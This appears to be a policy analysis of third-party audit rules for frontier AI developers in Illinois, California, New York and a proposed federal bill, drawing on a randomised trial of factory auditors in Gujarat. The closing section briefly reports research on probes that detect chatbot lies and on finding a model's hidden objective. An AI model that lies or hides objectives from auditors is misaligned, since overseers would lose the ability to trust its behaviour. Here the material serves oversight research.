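The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) imposes an audit duty on "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The law passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

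From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, such a company must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with section 10 of the Act. That section requires the developer to:

- publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and review it every year;
- follow the framework;
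- publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises its risk assessments;
- send the state's emergency agency regular summaries of the risks from using its own models internally, normally every three months;
- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about how well it follows its framework.

The last duty bears directly on audit claims. If a developer's press release overstated how well it had followed its own rules, that could be a violation for the next auditor to find, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The audit does not cover the duty to report safety incidents, because that duty is in section 15.

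The auditor must say whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the developer's internal controls. Skipping the audit and breaking the framework are both violations. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and the Act gives nobody else a right to sue. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.01% of that revenue, so the fine alone is a weak deterrent.

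Other parts of the Act, including its whistleblower protections, take effect a year before the audit duty, as Davis Wright Tremaine explains. The framework and audit duties begin on the same day, so an auditor hired in January 2028 would have almost no record of compliance under the Act to examine. Since the Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, the first reports might not appear until 2029.

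### The FRONTIER Act's two tiers

The federal bill's first tier closely follows the Illinois wording. It covers developers that had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. They would need a compliance audit within a year of the bill becoming law and every year after. The audit would be narrower than the Illinois one, checking only whether the developer followed its framework. But the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks, which no Illinois agency has the power to do.

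The second tier, for developers above the $5 billion revenue and $10 billion spending thresholds, covers roughly five companies, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*. They would need both the compliance audit and an adequacy assessment, in which a licensed IVO would examine the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards. The assessment covers models used only internally as well as those released. The IVO decides how often to report, but must do so at least every six months.

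The assessments would start a year after the government first licenses an IVO able to take on a client, so slow licensing would delay them. Penalties are up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a developer that went 30 days without a required IVO could owe up to $30 million.

### When a risk counts as acceptable

Someone assessing whether safeguards are adequate needs to know how much safety is enough. Under the bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, safeguards are adequate if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", taking into account the probability and size of both.

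Suppose people expect a model to bring $15 billion in benefits a year, and a catastrophe would cost $5 trillion in lives and property. On a simple reading, the model passes if the yearly chance of catastrophe is below $15 billion divided by $5 trillion, or 0.3%.

This test usefully allows a model that speeds up medical research to carry a risk that a toy could not, and it doesn't write into law a number that might soon be wrong. But it sets no upper limit on the risk. A model with $150 billion in yearly benefits could pass with a 3% chance of catastrophe every year. The bill does not say whether the developer's own profits count as benefits, or how to treat people who would bear the risk without using the model.

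The test also requires only that benefits exceed risk, so a model can pass even if its developer could remove most of the risk at little expense. Someone must estimate those benefits, but IVOs will mostly have expertise in risk, while the developer has the best sales figures and a reason to be optimistic.

With a fixed ceiling on risk, an assessor would not need to estimate benefits but would still have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. A drafter could keep the bill's test and add a second one that requires the developer to adopt any safeguard that costs much less than the harm it is expected to prevent.

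### What happens after a bad assessment

Suppose an IVO finds a developer's safeguards inadequate and sends its report to the developer and the Commerce Department on 1 March. The bill then sets this timetable:

- **By 15 March**, the developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommended corrections.
- **By 22 March**, or within seven days of the developer's answer if that comes sooner, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those steps are enough.
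- **By 31 March**, the developer sends the department its own report, including the IVO's opinion. It must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the IVO's assessment.

The timetable sets a deadline for the developer to respond but not for it to finish the repairs. This part of the bill penalizes violations such as failing to hire an IVO, refusing it access or missing a filing, but not having inadequate safeguards. An IVO could therefore state that the planned fixes are not enough, and the developer could keep selling the model. The department's licensing rules must address when corrective action is mandatory, which might close some of this gap. Otherwise, the pressure to finish repairs comes from publicity.

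The government has much more power if the danger is imminent, which the bill defines as "present or impending". An IVO that determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A developer that disobeys faces a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office. The 72 hours start when the IVO makes its determination, not when it first sees worrying evidence, so an IVO that takes a long time to decide would not break the rule.

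### Where the bill stands

In September Jay Obernolte, the bill's lead Republican sponsor, hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The House has not voted on the bill, and its text is likely to change. On 19 November Lori Trahan, the lead Democrat, published a summary of a new version that would not override stricter state laws. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported that ten days later she had not released the full text.

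Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte on a new version of the bill, which would add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats take control of both chambers in January, when any bill that has not passed has to start again. Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership that month, is drafting his own bill on testing and auditing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

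### New York's verifier bills

In New York, Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced S10373 in the New York State Senate on 15 May 2026. An identical bill, A11636, followed in the New York State Assembly on 29 July. Both went to committee. They would add to the RAISE Act a yearly check by a "third party verifier", who would report on four things:

- whether the developer followed its framework;
- where the framework needs more clarity or detail before anyone can judge compliance;
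- whether the developer's redactions were lawful;
- whether anything the developer told the public or the government about catastrophic risk is inconsistent with the verifier's findings.

The second item deals with frameworks too vague to audit. A New York verifier would have to report any promise that nobody can check, whereas an Illinois auditor could simply record no deviation. The fourth item would have the verifier compare the developer's claims with the evidence. Illinois auditors have a similar task but must look for statements that break the law, while a New York verifier could report a mismatch without deciding whether the developer had acted in good faith.

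| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | FRONTIER Act, assessment | New York S10373 and A11636 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who** | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $500 million revenue in a year | Over 10²⁶ operations, over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months | Over 10²⁶ operations, over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending in 36 months | Large frontier developers under the RAISE Act |
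| **Standard** | Section 10 of the Act, including the developer's own framework | The developer's own framework | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | The developer's own framework, plus its public statements and redactions |
| **How often** | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months | Yearly |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
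| **Status** | Law; audits from 2028 | Bill, not passed | Bill, not passed | Bills in committee |

### Which developers the thresholds miss

The Illinois and federal thresholds leave out different companies. Consider three that have each trained a model past 10²⁶ operations:

- A laboratory that spends $2 billion a year on AI and sells nothing needs no audit under either text, though both would make it publish a basic report on each model.
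- A start-up with $60 million in revenue and $1.5 billion in AI spending over three years needs a federal compliance audit but not an Illinois one.
- An electronics company that earns $600 million a year and spends $250 million of it on AI needs an Illinois audit but not a federal one.

Revenue shows whether a company can afford an audit, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous the company's models are. The laboratory with no sales could have the most dangerous model of the three. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on auditing, supports requiring audits for all frontier developers, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

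The objection to covering everyone is that computing gets cheaper, so a threshold set at a fixed number of operations will eventually cover small companies with ordinary models. A good compromise is to require a compliance audit if a developer exceeds either a revenue threshold or a spending threshold. King proposed this change for the bill's top tier, and it would cover all three companies above.

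### A developer that keeps a weak promise

Corvane is a fictional developer that earned $8 billion and spent $12 billion on AI over the past three years. Under its published framework, a model counts as dangerous in biology only if it can guide someone with no training through all ten steps of making a lethal pathogen without a mistake. Corvane has to add filters and check who its customers are only if a model meets that test.

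Corvane's new model guides biology students through nine of the ten steps. Corvane runs every test its framework calls for, records the results, has a senior manager review them, and releases the model without filters.

The Illinois auditor examines the tests, the records and the manager's decision, and correctly concludes that Corvane has substantially complied. The Act requires the framework to describe how Corvane sets its thresholds, but doesn't require the thresholds to be sensible. An auditor who thinks this threshold is reckless has no obvious place to say so, because the report's recommendations are about improving compliance. The auditor could object if Corvane had told the public that its model gave weapon-makers no useful help, since that might be a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Corvane would also pass the federal compliance audit, unless the Commerce Department's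 minimum requirements had already forced it to rewrite the framework.

The IVO asks whether the model's benefits outweigh its risk. The earlier figures were $15 billion in yearly benefits and $5 trillion in harm from a catastrophe. If the IVO estimates a 1 in 200 chance each year that the unfiltered model leads to a catastrophe, the expected yearly harm is $25 billion, and Corvane fails. If filters would cut the chance to 1 in 1,000, the expected harm would fall to $5 billion, and Corvane would pass once it added them. The IVO recommends filters, and the 30-day timetable begins.

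Corvane might still pass with a different IVO. An IVO that used other tests might put the unfiltered model's risk at 1 in 1,000 and approve it without filters. Filters that cost $50 million and removed four-fifths of that risk would prevent $4 billion in expected harm, but the bill's definition would not require them. Nobody could show from past cases which IVO was right.

A reader of the Illinois report can conclude that Corvane follows its framework, but not that the framework is any good. Of the 1,000 developers in the earlier example, 700 are sound. Suppose 200 of the unsound ones follow weak frameworks, as Corvane does, and 100 break good ones. An auditor who passes 95% of the developers that keep their rules and 20% of those that break them passes 665 sound developers, 190 with weak frameworks and 20 rule-breakers. A pass raises a reader's confidence that a developer is sound from 70%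 to only 76%. Even if the auditor caught every rule-breaker, that confidence would rise to only 78%, because developers with weak frameworks would still pass.

But the Illinois report is more useful to someone who also reads Corvane's framework. A biologist could see from the framework that the ten-step threshold is far too high, and learn from the audit that Corvane actually applies it. Without the audit, the biologist might assume the company was more careful in practice than on paper.

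A favourable IVO report would mean that a licensed assessor thought the benefits outweighed the risk, which could still be large. To judge whether the risk was small, a reader would need the IVO's estimates of the benefits and the risk, and the bill does not specifically require the report to include either.

### Standards that nobody has written

Illinois auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are the profession's rules for auditing financial statements. They cover how to plan an audit, gather evidence and stay independent, but not how to test whether a filter stops a chatbot from helping to make a weapon. The Act does not define the phrase or require any agency to write standards for AI audits.

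Accounting methods would work well enough for some promises. An auditor can use documents and interviews to find out whether Corvane ran a test before releasing a model and who approved the release. These methods work less well when a framework promises "robust" safeguards, because somebody has to decide what counts as robust and then try to break the safeguards.

If an Illinois auditor did careless work, the attorney general could not fine the auditor under the Act. The state would have to sue the developer for failing to have the kind of audit the Act requires, and the court would have to decide what is generally accepted in a field with very little agreement.

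The FRONTIER Act's compliance audit calls for generally accepted "approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods" rather than "standards". This wording more accurately reflects the state of the field but is easier to satisfy. The bill is stricter about IVOs, because the Commerce Department must set minimum requirements for their assessments, and an applicant's proposed tests must be approved before it is licensed. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, AVERI called the bill "the strongest federal proposal to date" but wanted its sponsors to clarify some of the auditing provisions.

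New York's bills would require a state office to decide by July 2028 what access verifiers need and what their reports must contain, and to review those rules every year. Until 2029 developers could choose any verifier without a financial stake in them. This seems the best of the three approaches to a field without standards, because audits can start early and a named office has a deadline for improving them. But the bills don't tell the office to set rules on how verifiers should test a developer's claims. A drafter could add that, and require verifiers to publish their procedures before they begin, so that critics can point out weak tests in time to change them.

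### Audits that go out of date

If a developer releases a new frontier model every two months, a year-old report covers none of its latest six models. Illinois requires the developer to publish its own report with each new model, but a release does not trigger a new audit. The Illinois Act also doesn't require auditors to say which models they examined or what period they covered. The FRONTIER Act doesn't require this in its compliance audits either, though an IVO must state the period its assessment covers.

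Developers can also change their frameworks. Suppose Corvane's next model completes all ten steps in May. Corvane could raise its threshold in June, publish a justification within 30 days, as the Act requires, and release the model in July without filters. The Act does not specify which version of the framework an auditor should use in December, and an auditor who used the new one could report that Corvane had complied. A drafter should require auditors to judge each decision by the framework in force when the developer ran the relevant tests, and to list every change that loosened it.

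The FRONTIER Act has several ways to keep its assessments current. Once an IVO reports that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, the developer has 21 days to send the department its response and the IVO's opinion of that response. The department can order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a safety incident or a major change to a model. It must revoke an IVO's licence if new technology has made the IVO's methods obsolete.

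These rules depend on the IVO hearing about changes. The bill gives the IVO access to information "upon request" but does not require the developer to tell the IVO about a new model or an incident. The developer must report serious incidents to the department within 72 hours, and a drafter could require it to send the IVO a copy.

More frequent audits would also help, but they cost more and take up scarce auditors' time. A cheaper rule would let developers cite a favourable audit only for the models and framework version that the auditor examined. Illinois developers already have to publish a report with every new model, so the law could require each report to state whether the last audit covered that model.

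## Choosing, paying and supervising the auditors

Annual audits by a competent auditor can still produce false passes if the auditor needs the developer to hire them again. The best evidence on how to remove that pressure comes from a two-year randomised trial of factory audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the trial with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

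### Factories that could not choose their auditors

Since 1996 a court order had required Gujarat's more polluting factories to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the factory's smoke and waste water, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could lose them for filing false reports, and could not serve the same factory for more than three years in a row. But each factory chose its auditor and negotiated the price. Factories paid about $480 on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the study, cost roughly $800, so some auditors were evidently reporting measurements they had not taken.

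The trial covered 473 factories. For a random half of them, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed $900.
- Engineering colleges, which could not audit these factories themselves, made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
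- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors, judged by those repeat readings, earned $1,050 per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned $700.

Late in the second year, the colleges also checked factories that were still under the old system, without warning their auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, but the colleges found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

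Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories assigned to them than at the factories that had hired them. So the improvement did not come simply from the new system attracting more honest firms.

These results allow a rough estimate of the false-pass rate *u* in a real audit market. Assuming auditors never reported a clean reading as a violation, auditors chosen by factories passed about 65% of the readings that broke the limit, and assigned auditors passed about 14%. Readings reported as within the limit really were within it about 66% of the time when factories chose the auditor and 92% of the time when auditors were assigned. The factory-chosen auditors disclosed only about a third of violations, which suggests that the 90% reporting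 rate Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed for hired firms could be far too optimistic, although some of Gujarat's auditors probably missed violations because they never checked.

Factories under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) about six months after the last audits. Most of the fall came from the dirtiest factories, which the regulator punishes most harshly, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. Capping a few extremely high readings shrinks the fall to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The new system did not change the share of factories that filed no report in a given year, which was roughly three in ten in each group, often because they claimed that the rule did not cover them.

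The trial cannot show which change mattered most, because every factory under the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues thought the changes depended on one another. With a central fund alone, factories could still look for a lenient auditor, and with repeat checks alone, auditors would still gain from a reputation for leniency. The effect of the bonuses is the easiest to separate, because they started a year later. Assigned auditors were already reporting more pollution in the first year, so the other three changes worked without bonuses. Reported pollution then jumped when the bonuses began, which suggests they helped.

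In January 2015 Gujarat revised its regular audit scheme to include random assignment, set fees and rechecks by academic experts, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the trial. The regulator's involvement from the start helped, as did agreement among factories and auditors that the old system did not work.

### What American rules leave to the developer

The Illinois law and the compliance audit in the FRONTIER Act use almost the same words about auditor independence. Under both, a developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor, negotiates the fee and can hire someone else the following year.

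A flat fee stops a developer from paying more for a favourable report, but the auditor may still go easy on the developer to be rehired. Suppose an auditor charges $2 million a year and expects to keep a client for five years. A harsh report in the first year would not reduce that year's fee, but it would put the other $8 million at risk.

Neither text defines "financial interest". An audit firm that earns $10 million a year from advising the developer on other matters might have one, but a lawyer could argue that it is only a supplier. The EU's Digital Services Act avoids this doubt by barring auditors from selling related services to the platforms they audit.

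In some ways, Gujarat's failed system was stricter than the one Illinois enacted. The Illinois Act requires "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models, but no official has to check this before the audit. The Act also sets no limit on how many years an auditor may serve one developer, and gives nobody the power to strike off a careless auditor.

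AI auditors may do better than Gujarat's. Illinois requires developers to publish a redacted version of the report, so critics can examine it. Evaluators like METR also depend on their reputation among researchers, and METR has criticised a developer that gave it access. But Gujarat's auditors had qualifications and certificates to lose, and many reported false figures anyway. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries. The trial is therefore strong evidence that auditors can fail badly when their clients choose them, but weaker evidence of how often AI auditors will.

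### California's designated and registered auditors

California passed two laws on auditors in September 2026, but neither requires anyone to hire an auditor. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, described them to MLex (2026) as the first step towards audit requirements.

SB 813 creates a mark of quality for auditors, called IVO designation. The state's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for it by 1 January 2028. An applicant will have to describe its methods and show that it has qualified staff and can manage conflicts of interest. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, which must consider failings such as misleading reports, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. It will consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. An earlier version described by the California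 Assembly would also have created an "advanced safety standard" for systems that go well beyond the minimum, but legislators dropped it.

According to GovBuddy's copy of SB 813, an IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", as long as the payment does not depend on the result. Part of the problem in Gujarat was that the market rate was lower than the cost of a proper audit. To address this, the agency could ask applicants to show that their fees cover the hours their methods require.

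AB 1405 creates a public register. The same agency must open it by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires registered auditors to:

- refuse work if a relationship with the company could reasonably be expected to impair their independence, though ordinary payment for the audit does not count;
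- refuse to audit systems or controls that they helped to design or run;
- state in each report what they could not examine;
- keep the evidence behind their results for ten years.

Auditors must also tell the agency which standards they apply and what supports any claim that their methods are accurate. The agency will publish this information, except for trade secrets, so a reader could see whether an auditor has ever measured how often it misses faults.

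The agency has no duty to test auditors before listing them on the register, and it must state that registration is not an endorsement. It learns of bad work mainly through complaints, which any member of the public can make, and it can choose whether to investigate. If it finds a violation, it can remove the auditor after giving them a chance to correct the problem. Licensed accountants follow their profession's rules on independence instead, and the agency passes complaints about them to the state accountancy board.

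Illinois developers have to start hiring auditors on 1 January 2028. California has until the same day to set its IVO criteria and another year to create its register. Unless California finishes early or another state acts first, the first Illinois auditors will start work before any state has vetted or listed them.

The register may not cover Illinois audits even after it opens. AB 1405 applies to audits of compliance with "state law", which in context seems to mean California's. It also does not affect audits required by another statute that took effect before its own provisions did. But both states' laws require frontier developers to follow a published framework, so an auditor checking that framework for Illinois would be examining controls that California also requires, and would be safest registering.

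### Whether the register could catch independent testers

AB 1405 defines a covered audit as one that assesses "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law. California already requires large frontier developers to follow their own frameworks. If a framework commits a developer to filtering requests for help with weapons, an independent tester who checks the filter is arguably assessing a system that the developer needs for compliance. The ban applies to any "person", and the definition does not require the company to have commissioned the audit.

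There are good arguments against this reading. AB 1405 describes an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system "on behalf of a third party", and only AI auditors can register. If the ban covered a graduate student working alone, she would have to register before testing but would be unable to. A court would probably avoid that result. The law also calls for the auditor to give the company a report with suggested remedies, which fits a professional engagement much better than a student's experiment.

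A tester who works for someone else faces more legal risk. Suppose a consumer group pays a computer scientist to check whether a hiring tool treats older applicants fairly, as state law requires. Because she is assessing the tool for a third party, she might have to register and pay a fee. The Act sets out no specific penalty for an unregistered person, and mentions referral to the attorney general only for registered auditors. But the company's lawyers could still cite the ban in a letter telling her to stop, which might deter someone without a lawyer.

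This problem arose as the bill changed. The California Assembly's *AB 1405* describes a version that covered only audits required by a state statute, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) also refers to audits carried out under state statutes. Under that wording, the ban would not have covered testing that no law required. The agency can write regulations before 2029, and should use them to limit the ban to audits that the audited company commissions or a statute requires. A legislature copying the register should put that limit in the law itself, because a later administration could change a regulation.

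### Federal licences, Virginia and certification

The FRONTIER Act would regulate IVOs much more closely than California does. An applicant for a licence would submit a plan describing its tests, how it would keep them up to date, its subcontractors and its staff's qualifications. The Commerce Department could grant the licence only if it found every part of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. Expert panels on particular risks would advise on granting and revoking licences.

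It may be hard for an IVO to stay independent of the industry while a few developers provide most of its income. The U.S. House bill would require each developer to "retain" an IVO. The bill's ban on payment tied to results covers only compliance auditors, and it leaves IVOs' funding to the department's rules on conflicts of interest. The department might be able to use those rules to set up a central fund, though a developer could argue in court that this went beyond what Congress had authorised.

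The department can revoke an IVO's licence for passing models with inadequate safeguards only if it finds out. Gujarat's auditors could also lose their certificates, but this did little to deter them while nobody repeated their measurements. If a poorly protected model never causes a disaster, its IVO might never be caught.

The department could order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings, which is the closest the bill comes to Gujarat's repeat checks. But the bill does not require the department to order one, or require a different IVO to carry it out. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, would report every year on how independent IVOs are and recommend improvements.

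Virginia has not yet chosen a system. A 2026 law, HB 797, requires a legislative commission to study the licensing of IVOs and recommend a bill, which legislators could consider in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition.

International standards offer another form of supervision. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements, including impartiality rules, for bodies that certify companies' AI management systems. The certificates cover how a company organises its work on AI, so they cannot show that a particular model is safe. Ghanem and Al-Bander find that the standard does not address whether the auditor's tools share weaknesses with the audited system, or whether the company could have altered the evidence.

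| System | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who vets the auditor | Who repeats the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | Factory | Factory | Regulator | Nobody |
| Gujarat, trial | Random draw | Central fund | Regulator | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | Nobody | Nobody |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Developer | Developer | Nobody | Nobody |
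| FRONTIER Act, assessment | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Left to regulations | Commerce Department | An IVO, if the department orders it |
| California SB 813 | Company, if it wants an audit | Usually the company | State agency, for IVOs only | Nobody |
| California AB 1405 | Usually the company | Usually the company | Nobody before registration | Nobody, unless a complaint leads to an investigation |

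### Scarce auditors, job offers and borrowed models

In both years of the Gujarat trial, more audit firms volunteered than the new system needed. Where there are only two or three IVOs, officials reluctant to revoke a licence will need lighter penalties to impose instead. California's agency will be able to suspend an IVO without ending its designation, and Congress could add fines for careless IVOs to the FRONTIER Act. SB 813 also makes universities and nonprofits eligible to be auditors, which should widen the choice.

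Auditors may also hope for a job with the company they are auditing. AB 1405 bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit, and bars a developer's former staff from auditing their own recent work for 12 months. An earlier version also barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit, but the enacted law does not, so they can apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

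A one-year ban on auditors joining the companies they audited might discourage good people from becoming auditors, because experts in frontier AI have few other employers. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act restricts the company and the audit firm instead of the individual. If a member of the audit team becomes the client's chief executive or finance chief, the firm generally cannot audit that client for a year. An AI law could apply the same rule to heads of safety and security, so that auditors could still move to ordinary engineering jobs.

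Auditors who use AI may choose a model made by the company they are auditing, and then the auditor and the company can miss the same faults. Suppose each misses 20% of faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, 4% of faults get past both. If the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5, 12% do. If they make exactly the same mistakes, 20% do, and the audit catches nothing the company missed.

Choosing a model from another company reduces the overlap but may not remove it. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. A person who repeats the most important checks without AI avoids the shared technology, though the person and the AI may still both struggle with the hardest cases.

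Ghanem and Al-Bander propose scoring each audit from 0 to 3 on three things: who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor shares with the audited system, and how hard it would be to fake the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three scores. An outside firm paid by the developer scores 2 for control, so an ordinary Illinois audit could not get the top grade. The scale makes it harder for an auditor to advertise its financial independence while relying on the developer's own model.

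None of the American rules explicitly specifies which models auditors may use. The FRONTIER Act would require licence applicants to list their technologies, so the department could refuse a plan that relied on the client's model. In California, the agency could treat such reliance as a relationship that impairs independence. At a minimum, rules should require each report to name the AI models the auditor used and the checks that people repeated.

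### Four changes and what they would cost

**Rotation** limits how long an auditor can serve the same developer. Gujarat's audits failed despite a three-year limit, probably because an auditor with a reputation for leniency could always find another factory. Rotation is also expensive, since each new auditor has to learn how a complicated company works, and it could give a developer an excuse to replace a strict auditor. A fixed three-year term that the developer can neither end early nor renew would be better, because the auditor would gain nothing by pleasing that developer. With three IVOs, a developer would get the same one back after a six-year gap.

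Under **pooled fees**, developers would pay a levy into a fund instead of paying their auditors directly, and an agency would pay the auditors from it. If five developers each needed two assessments a year, at an illustrative $2.5 million per assessment, they would together pay in $25 million a year. The FRONTIER Act already has a similar mechanism, under which the department collects fees from developers to cover the cost of a registration scheme. The main objection is that auditors would then depend on officials, who might set the fee too low or press auditors for convenient findings. Publishing the fee formula and fixing it for several years would reduce that risk. Pooled fees achieve little if developers still choose their auditors.

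**Random assignment** is the most direct way to stop developers from looking for a lenient auditor, and it costs little. Developers could reasonably object that they might be assigned an auditor who lacks the right expertise or has recent ties to a rival. To address this, the agency could draw only from qualified auditors and let developers reject one if they publish their reasons. Holding the lottery in public would also make it harder for officials to send a friendly auditor to a favoured company or a hostile one to a critic.

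A random sample of assessments would get **back-checks**, as Duflo and colleagues call Gujarat's repeat readings. If officials chose two of the ten assessments each year and repeated a quarter of the work in each, this would cost $1.25 million, or 5% of the fees. If each assessment had an independent 20% chance of being chosen, an IVO with two assessments a year would have a 36% chance of at least one back-check. The checkers should not compete for the same audits, which is why Gujarat used colleges. A university laboratory or government testing institute could do the checks. Developers would have to keep the tested version of each model available until the check was over.

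A chimney's emissions can be measured again to check the first reading, but competent assessors can disagree about whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks. Back-checkers should therefore concentrate on whether the auditor ran the tests it reported, whether the results can be repeated and whether the report matches the files. Bonuses should depend only on results that others can repeat, because auditors who earned more by agreeing with a second opinion about risk would have a reason to give the answer they expected others to give.

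Random assignment and back-checks, with a fee that covers the work, are the combination to try first, because they were the core of what worked in Gujarat. Congress could add them for IVOs, since the Commerce Department would already have a list of licensed auditors. Illinois has no such list, so it would need to give an agency the power to approve auditors before it could assign them. It could start back-checks before then, as soon as the first audits arrive.

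## Setting access, secrecy and publication

An auditor who was assigned at random and paid from a central fund can still give a false pass if the developer decides what the auditor sees. Suppose each unsound developer has one disqualifying fault, recorded in a single file, and the auditor never misses a fault in a file they read. Each developer hands over 60% of its files. If developers choose those files at random, the auditor passes 40% of unsound developers, and a pass raises a reader's confidence that a developer is sound from 0.70 to 0.85. If unsound developers know which file is damaging and withhold it, the auditor passes all of them, and the reader's confidence after a pass stays at 0.70, although the auditor read just as many files.

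### Four levels of assurance

The table sets out the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose.

| Level | What the auditor does | What a reader can conclude from a pass | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mainly examines one system | The system met the standard, if the company's information was right | Best current practice; proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
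| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | The conclusion covers how the company works, but the company could still have misled the auditor | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted | Little depends on the company's word, but deception remains possible | Not yet feasible |
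| AAL-4 | Checks enough to rule out important deception by the company | The company did not deceive the auditor about anything that matters | Not yet feasible |

At both levels that auditors can reach today, a favourable report depends on the assumption that the company did not try to deceive them. An unfavourable report depends on it much less, because a company has little reason to fake a fault in its own system. The level therefore matters most when the report is favourable.

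Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when they change. For example, a finding might state that a filter blocked all 500 test requests on the 3 March version. Illinois does not require its auditors to state a level of assurance or an expiry condition, but a drafter could easily add both requirements.

### How much an auditor needs

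Developers and auditors mostly argue about access to the model itself. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much that access helps an auditor compared with being able to ask the model more questions or having more computing power to analyse the answers.

A neural network processes an input through a series of layers, and an ordinary user sees only the final answer, not the values in the "hidden" layers. The researchers trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They gave the probes different combinations of the three resources and recorded the best score for each, which shows when more of one resource can make up for less of another.

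| Task for the probe | Models audited | Questions allowed | Size of probe (parameters) | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 | Questions and computing power |
| Detect a developer that passes off the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 | Access, especially to early hidden layers |
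| Detect a lie by a chatbot | 4 large language models | 100 to 3,000 per model | 1,200 to 30,000 | The first step into the hidden layers |

The fairness result makes sense statistically. Suppose a hiring tool accepts 60% of men and 52% of women. An auditor who tests 50 men and 50 women will typically misestimate the 8-point gap by about 10 points. With 5,000 of each, the typical error falls to about 1 point, without the auditor looking inside the model.

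Access matters far more when the developer may be cheating or the model may be lying, because a false answer can look normal from outside. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a team with a model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, while a team with only ordinary access did not. But when lie-detection probes were tested on kinds of lies they had not been trained on, deeper access sometimes added nothing, while extra computing power kept helping.

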